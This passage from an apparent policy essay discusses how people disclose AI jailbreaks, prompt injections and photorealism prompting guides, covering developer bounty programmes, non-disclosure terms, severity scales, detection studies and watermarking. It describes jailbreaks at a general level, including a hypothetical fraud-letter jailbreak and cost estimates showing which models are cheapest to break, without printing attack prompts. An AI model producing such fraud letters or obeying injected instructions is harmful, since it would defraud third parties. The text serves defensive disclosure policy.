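A short delay seems easier to defend than permanent secrecy. The discoverer of a new tell could first share it with the platforms and laboratories able to use it, then release the method after a fixed period. The secret would probably lose much of its value by then because, as the image results show, a method that catches one generator can do poorly on another. The discoverer should publish the error rates immediately, since people may already be facing accusations based on the method.

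## Reporting jailbreaks to developers before publication

Someone who discovers a new tell has to decide which platforms and laboratories to trust with it, but the obvious first recipient of a jailbreak report is the model's developer, which added the safeguard and can often strengthen it. Of the techniques covered so far, jailbreaks are therefore the most like software flaws.

Suppose a retired bank clerk finds wording that gets a popular chatbot to write letters in her old bank's name, telling customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. The chatbot normally refuses such requests. She wants the developer to block the trick before a scammer discovers it, and then she wants to write about it so that banks know.

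### Where a report goes today

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to report it to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Companies generally wanted reports of unauthorised access to data but often excluded jailbreaks. The study classed 46 companies as having clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

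The largest rewards are for invited testers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the filters on its most advanced model. Anthropic runs it on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and pay for reports of flaws. Accepted applicants get free access to the model and a set of harmful biology questions, and the reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

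OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions. It covered only the desktop version of the coding tool Codex and took applications for two months. In July 2026 OpenAI turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without the company's express consent, even one Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The dental tester's silence ended after sixty days, but these agreements have no such limit.

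Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder should wait while the developer works on a fix, but they object to indefinite secrecy because it mostly protects the developer's reputation. There is some safety reason to keep the exact prompt secret after a fix, since a small change might make it work again. That reason doesn't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to block it.

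Anthropic has more open terms for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, the company restored the model and launched a separate HackerOne programme for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak there without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

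Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to Anthropic's urgent need to show officials a credible process. The type of harm may also matter, because defenders can patch a program that a jailbroken model helped to attack, but nobody can take back instructions for a pathogen. That would justify withholding only the model's answers, though, and Anthropic's agreement for the biology programme restricts much more.

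They also write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological weapons. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks of that kind. Anthropic does not say there when it will reply or what the reporter may publish.

Other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Google excluded them when it set up a reward programme for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google asks people to use the feedback functions inside its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement, and a separate form for legal complaints warned that Google might take no action.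 Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) noted that Meta limited its AI bug bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about model safety to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company promises on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether anyone had read his report, though one case is not enough to judge how the company treats others.

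Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that when a developer records a danger, it creates evidence for later negligence suits. This incentive is weaker when the reporter keeps a dated copy of the report, because the company will find it harder to claim it didn't know about the problem.

### Jailbreaks for fraud, impersonation and fake intimate images

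The clerk's discovery does not fit the biology bounties, and it probably doesn't fit Anthropic's cyber programme either. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware as outside their scope, though separate filters cover some of those topics. Phishing that delivers malware is within scope. A jailbreak that produces a letter with an infected attachment might therefore qualify, while one that produces a letter asking for money would not, even though the customer could lose the same savings.

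The best way for a researcher to report a jailbreak to Anthropic is by email. As of May 2026, the company's general security bounty does not reward reports of jailbreaks or harmful content, but Anthropic invites people to email it about them with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks. It may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The clerk could argue that her jailbreak meets the first condition, although the people harmed would be the bank's customers, who might never have used ChatGPT. The second condition is harder to meet. In earlier rules for its security bounty, OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they were not discrete bugs that it could fix directly.

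Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs a bounty called 0DIN that pays people who report flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists payments of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails to produce restricted content. It excludes illicit substances for many models and copyright violations for a few, but lists no exclusion for fraud, impersonation or intimate images. 0DIN could still reject a report on one of these, so the clerk should follow its advice to send a short summary first. 0DIN promises to decide whether a report is in scope within three business days.

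| Channel | Who may report | Jailbreaks covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological threats | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal, biological threats | $50,000; less for partial success |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyberattack help from Fable 5 | None |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Anyone who applies | None as a rule | Case by case for other harmful flaws |
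| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Anyone eligible for payment | Most kinds, with exclusions for some models | $500 to $1,000 |

None of the bounties run by these developers, or by Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, openly invites jailbreaks for fraud, impersonation or fake intimate images. The developers have some reason to put biology first, since a weapon could kill thousands of people and a swindler can write a fake bank letter without AI. That argument is weaker for intimate images, because making a convincing one by hand takes skill, and the person shown can't avoid the harm by checking, as someone who gets a fake bank letter can by calling the bank.

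Intimate images also make it harder to provide evidence. Someone reporting a jailbreak would normally attach the output to prove that it works, but if the picture shows a child, possessing or submitting it may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave guidance on such cases. Google sends people who find illegal material to a separate legal form. CISA advises exploiting a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm it. This is even more important for intimate pictures of adults than for software, because each additional test may wrong somebody.

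### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic grades submissions to its biology bounty against an internal rubric and at its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to give findings low severity ratings, because they like to advertise how well their models resist testers. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies still dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Testers have the opposite incentive, since a serious finding brings them more money and attention.

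Software companies and researchers can use a common scale when they disagree about how serious a security flaw is. In a notice valid until June 2026, xAI asked people who reported ordinary security flaws to include a score from CVSS, a public system for rating their severity. For jailbreaks, it gave only an email address and didn't ask for a score.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks when it restored Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were working on it too. The scale has five levels, from 0 for a finding of no concern to 4 for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores four things and adds them up:

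- *capability gain*, meaning how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- *breadth*, the number of different tasks on which it works;
- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack;
- *discoverability*, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The grader may raise it, for instance when the developer cannot block the jailbreak soon, but may not lower it.

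Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This grading rule applies Shevlane and Dafoe's concept of counterfactual possession.

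The scale would need changes before anyone used it to rate jailbreaks for deception. Its score for capability gain depends mostly on whether the output helps experts, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores low, even though novices gain most from a published prompt. A scale for fraud would have to measure what novices gain, perhaps by comparing how many people fall for scam letters that novices write with and without the jailbreak.

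Publication raises the grade, because a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability. One that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. The clerk would therefore make her jailbreak more serious by posting it. The same rule makes an old jailbreak that anyone can find on social media more urgent to fix, even though nobody gets a prize for discovering it.

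### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A jailbreak may work on models from several developers, each with its own reporting form and terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find such a flaw to report it separately to every affected organisation. Longpre and colleagues found that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and saw little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that participants in the private bounties cannot be sure their agreements allow them to warn a second developer.

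Deceivers can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. If the clerk waits until every developer has fixed the problem, the slowest one determines when she can publish. A fixed deadline like CERT/CC's avoids that, but leaves the slowest developer's model exposed.

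A software flaw usually appears every time under the same conditions, but a chatbot may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Google's Aaron Brown and Mark Jaycox wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that when their staff could not reproduce a report, they could not tell whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the problem occurred only about once in a hundred attempts.

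If the clerk's wording works at that rate, an engineer who tries it 50 times has only about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. Confirming a fix is just as uncertain, because even if the chatbot then refuses 100 times in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At 3%, a swindler who automated 10,000 requests would get about 300 letters. For one type of attack on AI agents, OpenAI limits this problem by accepting only reports it can reproduce at least half the time. That saves its staff work but excludes rare failures that an automated attacker could still use.

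Fixes are also partial. Brown and Jaycox excluded jailbreaks from Google's bounty partly because they thought that any model might have an infinite number of them and that blocking them all might be impossible. They also found it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same, which matters in a programme that pays only the first reporter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

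In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by FAR.AI, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Safeguards that take seven hours to defeat will stop most people who want a fake bank letter, so reporting a jailbreak to the developer can be worthwhile even if a determined expert will eventually find another one.

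Stronger filters block more harmless requests, a drawback that software patches usually don't have. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its filters block to be sure of catching the harmful ones. If the chatbot's developer did the same for fake bank letters, the chatbot might refuse to write examples for the bank's own staff training.

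When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can strengthen its filters for everyone at once, and attackers have no patch to compare with the old version. A developer who needs months of silence before researchers publish a jailbreak must therefore justify the delay by how difficult the repair is.

Developers of open models have no such advantage, because they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and cannot change the copies people have downloaded. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that an old public jailbreak still worked on a newer open model. FAR.AI, which published their work, tells developers about flaws they can patch and the wider community about the rest. For an open model, an early warning mainly helps companies that build products on it, since they can add their own filters.

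In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on the blog mbgsec, security specialist Michael Bargury argues against private reporting for a related attack. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider takes control of another person's AI agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a web page. Bargury writes that blocking one such prompt achieves little because another will appear, often the same day, and that announcing a fix gives the vendor's customers false confidence. He would treat these prompts like malware, which security companies share publicly as soon as they can, usually as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents. He would save private reports for mistakes in how a vendor designed its agent.

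Bargury's warning about false confidence applies equally to jailbreaks, and is a good reason for developers to publish success rates after a fix instead of calling the problem solved. His main argument applies less well. He wants users to see how risky their agents are so that they can choose more limited ones, but the bank's customers can't choose, because the swindler picks the chatbot. Hashes would not help them much either, since changing one word of a prompt changes its hash.

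### Proposals for a better channel

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic in a joint 2025 blog post, hoping they would encourage responsible disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine summarised the post in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies advised developers to define a programme's scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could be costly and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. The article's headline goes further than the agencies did, since they left open how public such programmes should be and how developers should handle attacks that work on several models.

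Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements with a time limit. Under their proposal, researchers would still keep the full prompts and harmful answers private, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This is stricter than ordinary coordinated disclosure, which doesn't normally keep technical details secret for good, but it would be enough for the clerk. She could tell banks that a well-known chatbot had written convincing letters in a bank's name, and they could warn their customers without knowing her wording.

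Jailbreakers sometimes delay publication without signing an agreement. In July 2026, for example, Pliny the Liberator decided to delay publishing a universal jailbreak. A voluntary delay leaves the finder free to speak, which may suit people who refuse the bounties' terms. But the finder can end the delay at any moment, and no outsider is responsible for making sure the developer uses the time to fix the problem.

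Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let finders appeal to an independent specialist. A company could overrule the specialist only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include those decisions in its published statistics. They want bounties to run all year and cover more kinds of harm, and developers to make fuller use of an agreement, brokered by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, under which the Forum's members share information about jailbreaks.

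In the longer term they propose a *clearinghouse*, an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check who was reporting, grade the jailbreak with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. All of them would work under one limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from developers' contributions, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each company took to fix them.

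A clearinghouse would spare the clerk from writing to five companies, and no single developer could suppress her report. But developers who pay for it might influence how it grades reports, unless they commit the money for several years in advance. It could also receive more reports than it can review. The maintainer of curl found no vulnerability in more than half of the AI-generated reports he examined, and a clearinghouse open to the public might receive thousands that show only a chatbot being rude. OpenAI already excludes such reports from its safety bounty.

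FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, is a free online form that sends one report to several recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the reporter must answer six questions and may answer up to about thirty. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients, including developers, incident databases and CERT/CC.

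Reporters can stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems in the survey allowed. They can also download the report without sending it to anyone, which gives them the dated copy that a developer would find hard to ignore. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so the clerk could report her fake letters. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the form depends on developers choosing to engage. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers.

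The clerk also needs legal protection. She probably broke the chatbot's terms of use by asking for the letters, even though she only wanted to show that it would write them. Software companies often offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic's security bounty includes one, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not cover jailbreaks if the same rules exclude jailbreaks. Developers could remove that doubt by adding a sentence that extends the promise to anyone who reports a jailbreak privately and harms nobody in testing it. The promise would not bind prosecutors, so a tester who had posted the letters to customers could still face charges.

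## Photorealism guides, where there is no flaw to report

Someone who writes a photorealism guide has nobody to report it to, because the guide helps a model do what its developer built it to do, and the developer has often published much the same advice. The bank clerk, by contrast, knew to report her jailbreak to the chatbot's developer because the developer had tried to prevent it.

### What the guides change

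Image models tend to make pictures that look too good. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, list waxy or glossy skin, very soft hair and scenes that resemble a fashion shoot or a film still. Photorealism guides explain how to replace this polish with what an ordinary camera would record, such as uneven light, worn clothes and people who are not posing. Most of the advice is to describe the picture as a photographer would, by distance, lens and lighting. Similar guides exist for video models.

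OpenAI's current guide tells users to ask explicitly for a real photograph when they want one. In one example, the user supplies a photo of a woman, and the model shows her fleeing from a bear wrecking a campsite in Yosemite. The instructions call for a picture that someone at the scene could have taken, without film-poster lighting. Someone who wanted to fake a bear attack would need the same advice.

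Google advises users to "think like a photographer", and the technology site SlashGear gives similar tips in *How To Use Google Gemini AI To Create Realistic Photos*.

OpenAI's advice on photographs does not warn against deceiving people, although the company's separate usage policies forbid fraud and impersonation. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its current image models, tells users not to make images or videos that "deceive, harass, or harm" and refers them to its policy on prohibited uses. Both companies let anyone learn to make realistic pictures but restrict how people use them.

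### How well people recognise generated pictures

Researchers usually measure realism by showing people a mix of real and generated pictures and asking which are which. Results published since 2025 range from 85% correct to little better than guessing, largely because the researchers chose their pictures differently.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 volunteers between August 2025 and January 2026. Each judged 20 portraits, one at a time, from a pool of 70 photographs and 140 faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on portraits deliberately chosen to be difficult. Kamali and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 37,568 people in its main phase. They made more than 3,000 pictures with 2024 models and kept 450 that did not look generated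 at first glance. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with more specialised ones.

For video, *Synthetic Realities* (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. It gave nine video generators the opening frame of real footage and had each one generate the footage that followed. Twenty reviewers judged the results, three to a clip.

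| Study | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits, models of mid-2025 | 85% overall |
| Kamali and colleagues | Selected pictures of people, models of 2024 | 76% of fakes, 74% of photographs |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 58% of fakes, 80% of photographs |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Specialised scenes | 40% of fakes, 79% of photographs |
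| Pavão | Portraits chosen to be difficult | 54% overall |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video on several themes | 60% overall, 43% for clips made from text alone |
| Liang and colleagues | Video of crises | 60% of fakes, 72% of real clips |

The figure for clips made from text is based on only six clips, so one or two unusually convincing ones could have lowered it a lot. Liang and colleagues have much more data and found wide differences between generators. Reviewers recognised 76% of the clips from the easiest generator but 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, the hardest. About 4% of the generated clips (633) fooled all five reviewers who eventually saw them.

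Participants knew that they were looking for fakes, so they probably did better than people scrolling through a feed, who also look only briefly. Kamali and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of generated pictures after viewing them for one second and 82% after 20 seconds. In Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy among people using phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, so a 60-year-old would score about 18 points below a 30-year-old.

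### What a guide adds

No study appears to have isolated the effect of a photorealism guide. To do so, researchers would have to prompt one model for the same scenes with and without the guide's advice, then show every result to the same viewers.

The closest evidence comes from Kamali and colleagues, who learned techniques from online forums and refined their prompts step by step. They later reused the prompts behind 39 of their selected pictures to make 482 new ones, and kept them all. The selected pictures were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. With the same prompts, selection lowered viewers' accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. A person can therefore make pictures much harder to detect by choosing the best results, without any better advice.

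The prompt mattered too, since prompts that had produced one convincing picture tended to produce more. But the prompts differed in subject as well as technique. A request for a university lecturer's portrait worked well, while one for an astronaut's family photo, with husband and toddlers, worked badly. Some apparent skill in prompting may therefore just be the choice of an easy subject.

Kim and Kim asked participants on phones what had helped them decide. After adjustment for age, sex and other strategies, people who mentioned texture were 4 points more accurate than others, and people who mentioned a painting-like look were 2.4 points more accurate. Photorealism guides aim to remove these signs. The small differences suggest that removing them may not help a deceiver much, but the comparison is between viewers who did and did not mention the signs, not between pictures with and without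 them.

Guides probably add less as models improve. OpenAI's *Gpt-image-1.5 Prompting Guide*, written for an earlier model, already listed photorealism with natural lighting among that model's main abilities. OpenAI still advises users to ask explicitly for a photograph, so the default may not always look like one. But most people who wanted a fake photograph would think to do that.

Suppose one picture in ten from a plain request would get past an insurer, and a photorealism guide raises that to one in five. A fraudster who needs one picture makes five on average instead of ten, which saves a few minutes. Someone who needs a thousand different pictures has 5,000 to look through instead of 10,000, which could save days of work. Kamali and colleagues call human selection a bottleneck for producing fakes in bulk, so a guide may matter more to an organised campaign than to a driver with a grudge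 against an insurer.

### A bridge and a dented car

Soon after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, England, in December 2025, a picture on social media appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it carried out safety inspections. The bridge was undamaged, and 32 services ran late.

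Nobody can tell whether a guide played any part. That month, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) reported that the picture's origin was unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) describes it as an edited photo. If that is right, the picture looked like an ordinary photo because it began as one, and the prankster only had to ask AI to add the hole in the wall.

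Better realism might not have changed the outcome either. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). An anonymous phone call about falling masonry might also have stopped the trains. Because a railway has to check every plausible warning, a fake only needs to raise doubt, which is much easier than passing for real.

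Images used for insurance fraud have to be more convincing, because they must go undetected until the insurer pays. The British insurer Aviva is finding more claims backed by generated images, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters invent accident scenes and damage, according to Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud*. The £233 million covers all the fraud detected in 2025, including exaggerated claims, so it does not measure the cost of generated images.

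Photorealism guides could help with insurance fraud, since a claims handler may look closely at a picture that seems too polished. But a driver who wants to exaggerate a dent can start from a real photograph that already shows the right car, number plate and driveway, and an editing tool leaves most of that untouched. A guide is more useful to someone inventing a whole accident, including cars that may not exist, but an insurer can often catch that person by asking to see the car.

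### Nothing for an embargo to wait for

Coordinated disclosure starts with someone reporting a flaw privately so that it can be fixed. A photorealism guide reveals no flaw to report or fix, so the situation would be the same at the end of a sixty-day embargo as at the start.

Developers could make their models less realistic, so that a technique for restoring the realism would exploit a flaw they could fix. But this would stop film directors and advertising agencies as well as fraudsters, and people who want to deceive could switch to a model without the restriction. A narrower option is to make models refuse particular subjects, such as damage to identifiable bridges. A prompt that got around such a refusal would be a jailbreak, which its finder could report to the developer.

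The case for publishing also has limits. Some forums exchange prompts for fake intimate pictures of real people, and the harm there is obvious without an embargo. For general advice on lenses and light, however, an embargo like those used for software flaws would delay honest users without giving defenders useful time.

### Warning the people who rely on photographs

One possible substitute for notifying a vendor is to warn likely victims. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the American law firm Debevoise, identifies several: banks that accept photographed cheques, employers that repay expenses based on pictures of receipts, companies that check customers' identity from pictures of their passports, and insurers that pay for damage they have seen only in an image.

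Unlike most of the public, these organisations can act on a warning. An insurer can send an assessor or ask the customer to film the car during a video call. An employer can match the receipt to a card payment. A newsroom can phone somebody who lives near the bridge. None of these checks requires the guide. Knowing how often their staff accept generated pictures would help these organisations more, and they can find out by testing those staff.

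Such a warning would be hard to embargo, because thousands of firms would have to keep it secret. Many have also heard it already. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) describes Australian insurers organising jointly against doctored photos and invented paperwork, with defences that they say have not kept pace. They know about the threat but lack good ways to stop it, so warning them before publishing another guide would tell them little.

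Warnings can also hurt honest customers. Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, reviewers wrongly labelled 23% of real crisis footage as generated. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims contain a generated picture, and an insurer's staff judge as well as those reviewers did. They would catch 12 of the fakes and suspect roughly 223 honest customers. Sending an assessor to visit those customers would be expensive but fair, but if the insurer refused their claims, the warning would do more damage than the fakes.

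Another substitute is to publish guides together with advice on detection. Kamali and colleagues sorted the faults in generated pictures into five kinds, including errors of anatomy, errors of style and objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings. When viewers explained their judgments, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned objects that could not work, though more of the pictures the researchers examined contained such objects than errors of anatomy. Advice to check whether objects could work would therefore have told many viewers something new. It might also stay useful after the release of a guide that mainly corrects style, because asking for natural light does not tighten a guitar's strings. However, the pictures date from 2024, and newer models may draw guitars properly.

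People can also learn from examples, as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found after a half-hour lesson. Software is a weaker aid than it may seem. On the 633 clips that fooled every reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 55% across fakes and real clips, compared with 50% for guessing. Liang and colleagues also simulated the effects of sharing clips on social media, which cut the proportion of fakes that five specialised detector set-ups caught from 46% to 1.4%. A detection aid tested on clean files may therefore be nearly useless on the clips a newsroom receives.

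### Marking the picture instead of hiding the technique

A rule can also apply to the output instead of the technique. A *label* is a visible notice that AI made a picture. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that identifies the device or program that made it and lists later edits. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the picture that viewers don't notice but the right software can read.

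Watermarks are a good safeguard against misuse of photorealism guides, because the developer adds them whatever the user asks for. Google puts its SynthID watermark in every image its Nano Banana models generate, so it can publish advice on photorealism without weakening this defence.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, as reliably as is technically feasible. Companies must also design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic fakes of existing places, objects and events as well as people. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone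 takes editorial responsibility. Artists and satirists may disclose in a way that does not spoil the work.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

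Critics of labelling object that it binds only honest people, since a fraudster will not write "made by AI" under a picture of a dented car. The EU's disclosure duty does not apply to people acting privately, which would leave out the Lancaster prankster and the driver. Taking a screenshot usually removes the provenance record, and Kamali and colleagues note that slight cropping or compression can defeat watermark checks. Anyone can also run an open model on their own computer and turn off the marking.

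The most useful marks don't depend on the deceiver's cooperation. The AI company has to add the watermark, and a driver who uses a phone to fake a dent in a car may not know the mark is there or bother to remove it. A mark is also better evidence than a claims handler's eye, because a real photograph should almost never carry one. Determined fraudsters can avoid marks by using open models, but for now the results may be less convincing. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 69% of clips from the four open generators and 53% of clips from the five closed ones, whose owners can mark everything they produce. This disadvantage for fraudsters will shrink if open models catch up.

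A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real, because some models do not mark their output. People who get used to seeing labels may also trust unlabelled fakes more. Provenance records let honest people prove that a picture is genuine, and some cameras and phones can already sign a photograph when they take it. Signing would help customers whose real footage insurers now doubt, provided that insurers keep accepting other evidence from people whose phones cannot sign.

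## How much detail to publish: staged release and withheld prompts

An author who publishes a prompt or a jailbreak has to decide how much detail to include, from one sentence about the result to a finished program that anyone can use. More detail usually lets other researchers check more of the finding, but it also lets less skilled people apply the technique.

### Six levels of detail

Suppose the bank clerk has reported her jailbreak, the embargo has ended, and she starts writing about it. In each row of the table, she also publishes everything in the rows above it.

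| What she publishes | Which deceivers gain most | What outside researchers still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The finding: a popular chatbot will write letters in a bank's name | Skilled people who had not thought of trying | Check anything |
| A general description of the approach | Patient people who can rebuild it | Tell a false finding from a poor reconstruction |
| Examples with parts removed | People with enough experience to fill the gaps | Rerun her test |
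| The full prompt | Novices, who can paste it | Repeat her scoring exactly |
| Code that sends the prompt and scores the answers | People who can run a program and want thousands of letters | Very little, while the model stays available |
| A website that asks for a bank's name and returns a letter | People who would not otherwise have bothered | Nothing that the code did not already allow |

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar range for AI research, from basic insights through code and trained models to easy-to-use tools. Each addition extends their "Goldilocks zone" to less capable people. They warn that a paper without tools is also less useful to less skilled defenders, and that it often prompts someone else to build the tools. Siqi Chen built one from Wikipedia's list of tells.

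Researchers who want to check a result gain most from the full prompt. The code saves them work and removes doubts about scoring. The website doesn't help them further, so its author needs another justification, such as helping banks test their own staff.

### GPT-2

The best-known attempt at partial disclosure concerned a model instead of a prompt. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on request. OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the training data, which came from eight million web pages. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

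OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model were divided. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academic researchers were largely hostile, and some said the model was nothing special. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

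In May 2019 OpenAI adopted *staged release*, which means publishing a model or method in steps, with pauses to watch for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) records the steps.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and text-generating code |
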